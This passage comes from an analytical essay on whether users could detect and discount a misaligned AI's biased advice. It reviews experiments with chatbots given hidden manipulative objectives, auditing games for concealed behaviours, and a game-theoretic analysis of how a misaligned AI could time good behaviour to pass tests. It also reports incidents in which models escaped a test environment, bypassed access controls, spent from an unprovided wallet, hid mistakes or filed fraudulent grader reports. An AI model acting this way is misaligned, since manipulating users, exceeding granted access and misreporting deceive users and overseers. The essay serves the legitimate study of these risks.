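Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. But because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, a promoted book was on average as good as any other, so learning about the promotion gave people little reason to reject it. People might react more strongly if they learned that an AI had steered them towards something bad for them.

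### Advice that favours a harmful option

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested a chatbot that promoted bad choices. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful product was available only by pre-order and had few or no reviews, another was over budget, and a third had a subscription that would eventually push its cost over budget.

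Participants rated the four options, exchanged at least ten turns with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. One version of the chatbot was neutral. Another had a hidden objective, to promote a particular harmful option. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points for success, 50 if the participant chose a different harmful option and none if they chose the good one. A third version had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

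| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The switches include moves from one harmful option to another. The effects of the hidden objective were between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

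The tactics gave the chatbot no extra influence. In the financial situations, they may have made its ulterior motive easier to notice. Of 38 people, 11 mentioned one, compared with 5 of 38 without the tactics, though that difference could be due to chance. Nobody had asked participants about ulterior motives, so more of them may have been suspicious without saying so. Still, between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful.

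Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, without sophisticated tactics. But even the chatbot without the list of tactics was told to consider the participant's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before answering, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a chatbot would have with only the objective.

The financial results are evidence against the view that people will reject bad advice because it looks implausible. The participants had descriptions of all four options, so they could have seen that a product was over budget or had hardly any reviews. Many still moved towards a harmful option after the conversation. However, they had nothing to lose, because they were choosing for an imaginary person and nobody bought anything.

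### Harmful and prosocial objectives

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in belief instead of choices. The 1,035 American and British participants each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally a good idea even when the risk is high. They rated it again after 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o.

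Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden objective, such as encouraging people to spend more, work too hard or depend on AI. Others had a prosocial one, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives or encouraging people to seek support offline. A third set was neutral. Half of the chatbots in each set also had a profile of the participant, including their personality and values.

| Objective | Average shift without a profile | Average shift with a profile |
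|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

For chatbots with an objective, a positive number means a shift toward that objective. The difference between harmful and prosocial objectives was highly significant, explaining about 7% of the variation that remained after allowing for the profiles (partial eta squared = 0.067). The profiles had no significant effect, which counts somewhat against Mercier's expectation that any gain in persuasion would probably come from tailoring arguments to the individual.

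Shen and colleagues report that chatbots with hidden objectives moved beliefs by 5.8 points on average, compared with 1.4 for neutral ones, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The 5.8-point average is hard to reconcile with their four averages for hidden objectives, which give an overall mean of about 4.2. Reversing the signs of the two prosocial averages gives 5.8, so the comparison appears to count shifts against the prosocial objectives as successes. Comparing only the harmful objectives with the neutral chatbots gives a clearer result, an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

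Shen and colleagues suggest that harmful objectives had more effect because they pushed people towards beliefs they initially resisted, so their views had more room to change. People may already have held the beliefs that the prosocial chatbots encouraged. Alternatively, an ordinary chatbot may already give much the same advice as a prosocial one. If the signs are reversed as above, the prosocial and neutral chatbots had almost identical effects. Under either explanation, the result doesn't show that harmful arguments are inherently more persuasive.

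The researchers also asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had seemed, but their paper doesn't report the answers. Of nine automated scores for manipulation, honesty or persuasion, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.14). Four language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change in belief directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. A filter that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss many of the conversations that change people's minds most.

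### From assigned objectives to misaligned AI

The three experiments show that ordinary language models can pursue a hidden aim without most users reporting it. In each one, researchers wrote the aim into the chatbot's instructions, so the results don't show how often AI systems develop aims of their own or whether such systems would try to hide them. Two of the experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and more capable models may be better at persuading people and at hiding that they are doing so.

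A misaligned AI could be harder to notice than these chatbots. They pursued their objectives in every conversation, whereas a patient AI could behave well in almost all of its conversations. Shoppers also expect sellers to promote products, but they might not know what to look for in a misaligned AI. But an AI that was unaware of its own bias wouldn't try to conceal it. It might treat the options as unevenly as the persuading chatbot did, and about as many people might notice.

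The low stakes limit what the experiments can show about the credibility argument. As in the lease example, a shopper can reasonably follow a chatbot she barely trusts if she would lose no more from a bad recommendation than she would gain from a good one. Choosing a sponsored book is therefore not evidence that she would follow an AI's advice when she could suffer a serious loss. Sabour and colleagues used options that would have been harmful in real life, but their participants risked nothing. None of the experiments tested whether people limit how much they risk on an AI's advice when their own savings or safety are at stake.

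The exchanges were also short. Salvi and colleagues' participants typically finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, and Shen and colleagues' sessions took about 20. Someone who used the same assistant for a year would have more chances to spot a pattern, but might also trust it more and check it less. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could strengthen the chatbot's influence or make people more sceptical.

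Only participants in the labeled group had a particular reason to suspect the chatbot before they began. Salvi and colleagues think people may get better at detecting persuasion as they learn that shopping assistants can use it. If news outlets reported on one assistant's sponsored recommendations, its users would at least know which products to be wary of. A misaligned AI's first users would have no such reports, and if they noticed nothing, later users would have none either.

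## How far people discount an AI they are told is biased

Even if users learned that an assistant was biased, knowing this would protect them only if they acted on it. The fourth step of the credibility argument assumes that people who know a speaker's bias will work out how reliable each message is and discount it accordingly.

Research on cheap talk between people gives mixed evidence on whether receivers discount a sender they know is biased. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that receivers often trust such senders too much, even where theory predicts that messages will carry no information. In other studies it reviews, receivers were too cautious. Researchers have since tested the question with chatbots by telling some users about a bias and measuring how much less the chatbot persuades them.

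### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT about one of these beliefs. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

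Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, which could lead to "subtle biases" against their own side. The fourth group read the same warning as the third, along with facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

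| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Warning about the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same warning, with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The general notice in the second group made almost no difference. With the strongest warning, the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%, but ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its average influence.

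Ignoring ChatGPT altogether would have been unreasonable, since the warning described only a slight and possibly unintended slant. ChatGPT was also defending the expert consensus, so people who discounted its arguments were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. A warning about bias makes good advice less persuasive too, unless people can tell it from bad advice.

Participants don't seem to have corrected for the direction of the bias. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control. A left-leaning AI would be more likely to defend rent control, so an argument against it should be unusually credible. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief ChatGPT argued against fitted the person's party. People seem to have treated ChatGPT as an opponent. Those who read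 the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, though they were no more dismissive.

### Warnings about motives

A warning can reduce an AI's influence without specifying the direction of its bias. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Some first read a warning that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. On average, warnings cut the change in views by 48%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 60%.

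In the second experiment, some people also read which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made little difference. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points out of 100 and the one that named the side reduced it by 3.5, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for either.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice may have failed because it presented bias as a flaw that designers were trying to fix, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility of a motive. The two studies also used different topics, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, premise 3* is slightly too strong. People who suspect a motive may not need to know the direction of the bias in advance, because an AI that argues for one side reveals it during the conversation. This doesn't apply when an AI only reports a number, such as 0.60 for a roof's damage,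 because people can't tell from the number alone whether it is too high or too low.

After the warnings, people's trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not a significant change. People can apparently become warier of political arguments from an AI without becoming much warier of AI in general. That is useful if most AI advice is good, but a warning about politics may not protect someone who later asks an AI about something else, such as a lease.

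In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing participants a chatbot's actual instructions halved its influence. Participants who saw the instructions also argued back more and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier.

### Disclosure during the conversation

A chatbot's interface can also highlight manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested one such interface, DISARM, with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective adapted from Shen and colleagues' experiment, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

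About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked every reply that contained a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might influence the reader and identified the hidden incentive behind it. A summary kept a running count of the tactics and incentives.

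People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 points for the remaining shift, so the chatbot may have kept anywhere from very little to about 40% of its influence.

People's agreement that the chatbot had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, or by 0.84 standard deviations. Their intention to act on its advice fell less, by 0.52 standard deviations. People using DISARM went along with the chatbot without resistance in 40.5% of their messages, though some of these messages came before the first notice. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of messages and disputed its advice about six times as often.

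Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose which tactic and incentive to use, if any, and DISARM showed people that choice. When Smith and colleagues had a separate language model identify tactics from the conversation alone, its labels matched human annotators' labels barely more often than chance. The DISARM experiment therefore tests the credibility argument's fourth step by giving people the knowledge that the third step assumes. It shows that people heavily discount what an AI says when an informant with access to its plans keeps telling them what it is doing. Some people may also have reported smaller changes in belief because they didn't want to admit that a chatbot they knew to be manipulative had influenced them.

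### Does the timing matter?

The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study cut persuasion by 28%, while DISARM cut it by 78%. People read the warning once, before they began, whereas DISARM kept tagging specific examples of manipulation. Identifying the specific items an AI is promoting isn't always enough, since the "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested had little effect. DISARM's users were also talking to a chatbot that really was manipulating them. ChatGPT, used in the first study, gave truthful arguments, so people who looked for signs of bias may have found few.

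In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues varied the timing. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot's help. At ten points, the chatbot was scripted to give a manipulative reply, such as a glowing description of a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. A separate AI, shown on screen as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation.

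Before starting, two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups got a warning whenever the monitor detected a manipulative tactic, and one of them also had to write a reply to each warning.

| Group (30 people in each) | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
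| Live warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the group with dismissable warnings differed significantly from the group with no help, with 13% choosing the worse hotel compared with 50%. The experiment had few participants and didn't find a significant difference between live warnings and briefings. Live warnings that required a reply did slightly worse than either briefing. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that timing explains DISARM's larger effect.

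The dismissable warnings worked even though the monitor raised about four alarms per person at points where the script called for no manipulation. The warnings didn't make people more likely to report manipulation, though. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted manipulative messages, and the groups gave similar ratings afterwards of how much manipulation there had been. People can evidently resist advice without saying that anything is wrong with it. So in the experiments with hidden objectives, where few people reported suspicion, some of the others may still have discounted the chatbot's advice.

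### What a rational listener would do

To judge whether people discount too little, one needs to know how much they should discount. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed a model of an ideal listener. It treats a speaker as pursuing a mixture of the listener's gain and the speaker's own:

λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain,

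where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The larger this total, the likelier the speaker is to recommend the option. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation to how good the option probably is.

Suppose a credit card is equally likely to be good or bad for the listener. In a simplified version of the model with made-up numbers, the card is 77% likely to be good if a stranger recommends it and earns nothing from doing so. If the stranger earns a large bonus, the figure is 54%, because the bonus is enough to explain the recommendation. For a romantic partner, who is much more benevolent, the figures are 96% without the bonus and 92% with it.

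A later manuscript, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, tested the model on people. In the first experiment, 626 Americans judged recommendations about credit cards, houses and medicines. For the credit card, the recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner, and would earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99.

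A simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, predicted individual answers about as well as the rational model. The two made different predictions in the second experiment, with 555 people, because the speaker's reward was now aligned with the listener's. In the credit-card case, for example, the speaker and listener split the bonus. The simple rule still predicts that a larger bonus will make people more suspicious, but people became more trusting, as the rational model predicts.

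These results are good evidence that people adjust in the right direction when they know who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain. They are weaker evidence that people adjust by the right amount, because correlations measure the pattern of the ratings and the researchers fitted some of the model's parameters to participants' answers. People may also find active deception harder to handle. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed a rectangle's size and position from clues given by sources with different intentions. The paper reports limits in how people reason about random and deliberately misleading clues.

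The lease example gives a rough idea of what the chatbot results would mean for a rational listener. At a trust level of 0.9, hearing "good" raises the shop owner's estimate that the lease is good from 50% to 91%, a rise of 41 points. If a warning makes this rise smaller, one can work out how far her trust must have fallen:

| Reduction in persuasion | Implied trust level | Largest loss worth risking |
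|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 10 × the gain |
| 28% (strongest warning about the other party) | 0.74 | 4 × the gain |
| 48% (warnings about motives) | 0.60 | 2.5 × the gain |
| 78% (DISARM) | 0.30 | 1.4 × the gain |

By this measure, even a 28% reduction is a strong reaction to a vague warning, because it cuts the risk she should accept by more than half. DISARM's users had much better evidence. A listener who was certain that the chatbot didn't care about the truth would not have changed their opinion at all on its word alone, and DISARM's users came fairly close to that.

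The calculation treats everything a chatbot says as cheap talk, but chatbots also give arguments, which can be useful even from a biased speaker if the listener can check them. A rational listener should allow for the facts a biased speaker leaves out, but has no reason to reject the true ones it includes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants still moved 6.3 points after reading the chatbot's instructions, which could reflect good arguments, too much trust or both. None of these experiments asked people to risk much on the advice of an AI they had been warned about, so it's also unknown whether people would reduce their risks as the table suggests.

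### When the listener is also an AI

If the shop owner had her own AI assistant read messages from the landlord's AI and decide what to do, her protection would depend on how well the assistant discounted them. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kinds of recommendations that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. For four leading language models of the time, including GPT-4o, the correlations between their judgements and the rational model ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Three models built for extended reasoning did worse, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.72.

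Wu and colleagues then gave three of the leading models transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. Each model rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The product ratings now hardly followed the rational model, with correlations below 0.2. A sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. The models did better with short transcripts, so details in the longer ones may have distracted them. Some of those details may also have been legitimate evidence about the product, which the rational model ignores.

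More recent models have a similar weakness. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks, such as choosing the best of several online listings without falling for a scam. Another AI gave them advice, either to help them or to make them fail. The models succeeded about 70% of the time without advice. Malicious advice lowered this by 41 percentage points, and good advice raised it by 20.

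When asked to rate the actions the adviser recommended, the models gave harmful ones an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could tell bad advice from good but often followed the bad advice anyway. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly found that six models reliably detected fabricated statistics when shown them alone but accepted them when weighing several sources that disagreed.

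Robinson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO", with an invented six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. The first agent took this as authorization and ran the code.

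Telling the models that advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the 41 points. Robinson and colleagues recovered 36 with a procedure that keeps the adviser's words out of the decision. One query extracts the adviser's recommended action, a second rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. A formula uses the ratings to update an estimate of how useful the adviser is, then selects one of the two actions.

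The warning also made the models 16 points worse at using good advice, and the procedure made them 17 points worse. If every success counts equally, the warning is worthwhile only when more than about 46% of advisers are malicious, and the procedure only when more than about 32% are. With mostly honest advisers, either one would do more harm than good on average, unless the mistakes it prevented were much worse than the ones it caused.

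## How a hidden bias could be exposed or made harmless

DISARM's warnings reduced a chatbot's influence more than any others that researchers have tested, and DISARM had access to the chatbot's own plans. A misaligned AI's developers come closest to having such access. They can question the model for weeks, search its training data and examine its internal workings. If they found a hidden bias and published it, premise 3* could become true even though users had noticed nothing. Users might also be able to protect themselves without knowing the AI's interests, by checking its claims, consulting rival AIs or distrusting all AIs.

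### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Researchers test these searches with auditing games. One team trains a model to have an objective and keep it secret, and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

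AI systems can now audit other models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic reports that an AI agent won 42% of its attempts at an auditing game previously given to human teams. The agent used conversation, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internal workings. The task is much harder without the training data, but a tool described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) helps. One copy of a model turns the numbers the model computes internally into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Without the training data, auditors with this tool found a hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, while auditors with only other tools found it less than 3% of the time. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, so Anthropic tries to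 confirm them by other methods.

This matters because developers may find no data that reveals a model's misalignment. Anthropic notes that the data responsible might be extremely rare, or that the misalignment might not come from any specific data.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and steering users towards emotional attachment. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the most helpful extra tool. On the hardest group of models, its success rate averaged 22.2% across tools. These rates somewhat overstate the auditor's ability, because it had ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right.

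Suppose the shop owner's trust in an AI is 0.9 and she learns that it has passed an audit. If aligned models always pass, and misaligned ones pass whenever the auditor misses their bias, her limit on stakes rises as follows:

| Chance that the audit finds a hidden bias | Trust after a pass | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 10 × the gain |
| 22% | 0.920 | 13 × the gain |
| 36% | 0.933 | 15 × the gain |
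| 58% | 0.955 | 22 × the gain |
| 99% | 0.999 | about 900 × the gain |

Ten independent audits, each with a 36% success rate, would find about 99% of hidden biases. But some biases are harder to find than others, so repeating the same audit helps less than this suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor, using conversation alone, identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Two of the extra tools raised that to 15 of 16, so an auditor should vary its methods.

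Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested audits on something closer to biased advice. They trained models to answer medical questions with one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. It did best with the racial bias and worst with the age bias. It also did much better with models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). A patient would be unlikely to notice such a bias, because it shows up only in comparisons between patients.

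In all these games, researchers had deliberately given the models a bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools which help auditors find implanted behaviours may not help as much with ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that implanted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. But developers can use stronger auditors than Haiku 4.5 and combine them with human experts. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

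*A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests checking whether a model secretly serves somebody by drawing up a prioritised list of people and organisations, then testing the model in situations where their interests are at stake. A model loyal to somebody who isn't on the list could pass these tests.

### Tests that an AI can't distinguish from real use

A misaligned AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a developer who prevents this by making the tests look like real use and erasing the AI's memory of each one. Developers can keep the AI from remembering earlier tests by running many identical copies of it.

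In the simplest version, the developer runs N tests and releases the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. A misaligned AI gets R if the developer releases it and it misbehaves, −1 if the developer releases it and it behaves well, and 0 if it is never released. It can't tell the tests from real use, so it must behave well with the same probability, p, on every occasion. Its expected payoff is

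pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p].

The first factor is its chance of passing every test. If it always behaves well, the developer will release it, but it will never misbehave and will get −1. If it never behaves well, the developer won't release it. Its best choice lies in between:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With ten tests and R = 8, p is about 0.81, so the AI has a 12% chance of passing all ten.

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned AI passes if R = 1 | Chance that it passes if R = 8 |
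|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 12% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

More tests make the AI more careful, but p always stays below R/(R + 1), so its chance of passing them all falls towards zero. Even a misaligned AI that passes may behave well in real use, because it can't rule out that it is still being tested.

The developer only needs to know how to recognise bad behaviour afterwards, not what the AI wants. For example, it could ask the AI for advice about old leases whose results it already knows. Assuming that a misaligned AI would rather stay unused than behave well is a worst case. Chen and colleagues show that if the AI would rather behave well than stay unused, the developer can get it to behave perfectly.

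The method can still work if the AI recognises some of the tests. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will expose almost every misaligned AI, as long as anything it might notice in real use also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. Anthropic's tool gives an idea of how close existing tests come to meeting that condition. It found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of runs in an experiment that gave Claude a chance to take destructive actions while coding, on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. So the tool detected no suspicion in most of the tests, although it may have missed some.

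The condition fails if the AI can wait for a sign that appears only in real use. For instance, after a year of detailed work for one customer, an AI might reasonably conclude that no tester would have gone to so much trouble.

Another difficulty is that the aligned AI in the model never makes honest mistakes, whereas a real one might. If it made a mistake in 5% of tests, a developer who required 50 perfect results would reject it 92% of the time. Allowing a few failures would keep more aligned AIs but also let more misaligned ones through.

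A developer that can't erase the AI's memory could keep it unsure whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random. But this works only if the developer can commit to the plan. On the last occasion the plan allows, a misaligned AI would know that it was in real use and would misbehave. A developer that foresaw this would refuse to release the AI at that point unless it already trusted the AI enough to release it untested. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment, the tests have no value.

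### How long a developer's knowledge stays private

Users benefit from a developer's discovery only if the developer acts on it or tells them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, set out how the company would disclose misbehaviour by its models and described six cases from the previous six months. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that these included models hiding mistakes and making up data.

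Outsiders exposed an earlier episode. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

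By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them dated from May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. For example, on 26 June, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September and published the case in October.

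Two of the cases also show the risk of having other AIs do the checking. In June, a model bypassed the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI that graded the task didn't consistently treat this as a problem. In October, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

The model that downloaded the hospital data was internal, so the public wasn't relying on its advice. But a company's staff may rely on an internal model, and they need to know about its misbehaviour too.

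California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law can make a developer report something it hasn't found, and in the wallet case, more than two months passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. It's also unclear whether these laws would cover such a case. OpenAI marked only two of the four cases it published that week as "critical", and that label doesn't determine whether the laws apply.

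Even a timely report may not reach users. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that reporting systems differ in who receives the reports and what happens afterwards. If a developer reports only to a regulator, users will learn nothing from the report unless the regulator passes the information on.

Developers can shorten the first delay by looking for misbehaviour in real conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI describes using AI models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. This should work well when users object to something, but less well for a hidden objective like the ones researchers gave to shopping chatbots, which most people didn't notice.

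### What an incident report tells a user

Suppose the shop owner reads about the hospital data just before asking the same company's AI about a lease. She learns that one of the company's internal models ignored a restriction in order to finish a task, but not whether the model she is using would do the same, whether it wants her to sign leases, or whether its advice is any less reliable than before.

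The report should still lower her trust if companies with misaligned products are more likely to have such incidents. If they are twice as likely, her trust should fall from 0.9 to about 0.82, and her limit on stakes from 10 times the gain to 5.5 times. The fall should be smaller if the company reports more incidents only because it looks harder for them. Either way, she should lower her trust equally in all the AI's advice, because the report gives her no reason to single out leases.

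Reports of models hiding mistakes and making up data are more useful to her, because they describe something that could happen in an answer. She could ask for sources and check them. To correct for a bias, she would need a report that identified the product, the kind of advice affected and the direction of the error. For example, a company might announce that its assistant had recommended too much insurance between March and June. Customers could then review the policies they had bought. By then the company would probably have fixed or withdrawn the assistant, so the report would mainly help people undo past mistakes.

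Published reports may help groups more than individuals. A report that everyone has seen can give people the shared knowledge they need to act together, as the ministry officials did to get their adviser withdrawn. A regulator can also demand better tests without knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### Checking the claim instead of the speaker

A user who can check what an AI tells her doesn't need to know its interests to make her decision. Suppose a surveyor could tell the shop owner for certain whether the lease is good. At a trust level of 0.9, after the AI has said "good", she would sign without the surveyor's answer and gain about £1,800 on average. With his answer, she would sign only good leases and gain about £9,100 on average, so the answer would be worth up to about £7,300 to her.

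She can rarely check everything. If the AI makes ten claims about the lease, one of them false, and she checks two at random, she has a one-in-five chance of catching the lie. If the lie would earn the AI £10,000 only if it goes undetected, telling it is worthwhile unless the penalty for getting caught is more than £40,000. She could do better by checking the claims that matter most to her decision. But a penalty deters the AI only if the AI cares about it, and she may not know what the AI cares about.

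*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies limited checking with MixTalk, a game for language models. One model knows the facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them to a second model, mixing statements that can be checked with ones that can't. The second model must estimate the true facts with a limited budget for checks. The first model incurs a penalty if a fully reliable check contradicts one of its statements.

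In tournaments between five leading models, the best senders were often among the weaker receivers. Senders invented checkable facts, exaggerated uncheckable ones or left things out, depending on what the receiver could check. Receivers improved when Mahmud and colleagues gave them written advice drawn from the most successful earlier games. But both models knew from the rules what the sender was trying to achieve, so the study doesn't show how well a receiver would choose its checks if the sender's aim were hidden.

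Knowing a speaker's aim matters most when the speaker leaves something out. Suppose three people are selling cars, one good, one average and one poor, and each can show a reliable inspection report for free. The seller of the good car shows hers. Buyers infer that a seller who shows no report has an average or poor car, so the seller of the average car shows his too, and buyers can then tell that the remaining car is the poor one. Economists call this unravelling, and it works because buyers know that every seller wants a high price. If an AI advising a shop owner leaves out a fact about a lease, she can't tell whether the fact was good or bad news unless she knows which way the AI is biased.

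A misaligned AI might rely on omissions more than on lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI can often persuade without explicit lies by highlighting some pieces of evidence and ignoring others. Every claim would then pass a check, and the owner would have to search for missing facts herself. An organisation that makes many similar decisions can instead restrict what it shows the AI, as Fudenberg and Liang recommend.

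### Advisers with different biases

Another source of missing facts is a second AI with different aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when several misaligned advisers can together be as useful as one aligned adviser. Their main condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' interests roughly matches the user's:

user's payoff ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c,

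where U₁, U₂ and so on are the advisers' payoffs, the weights w are not negative, and c is a constant.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AIs that care about patients but also favour a sponsor's drug. Suppose that each of two AIs values the patient's benefit but gets 2 extra points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit | 5 | 6 |
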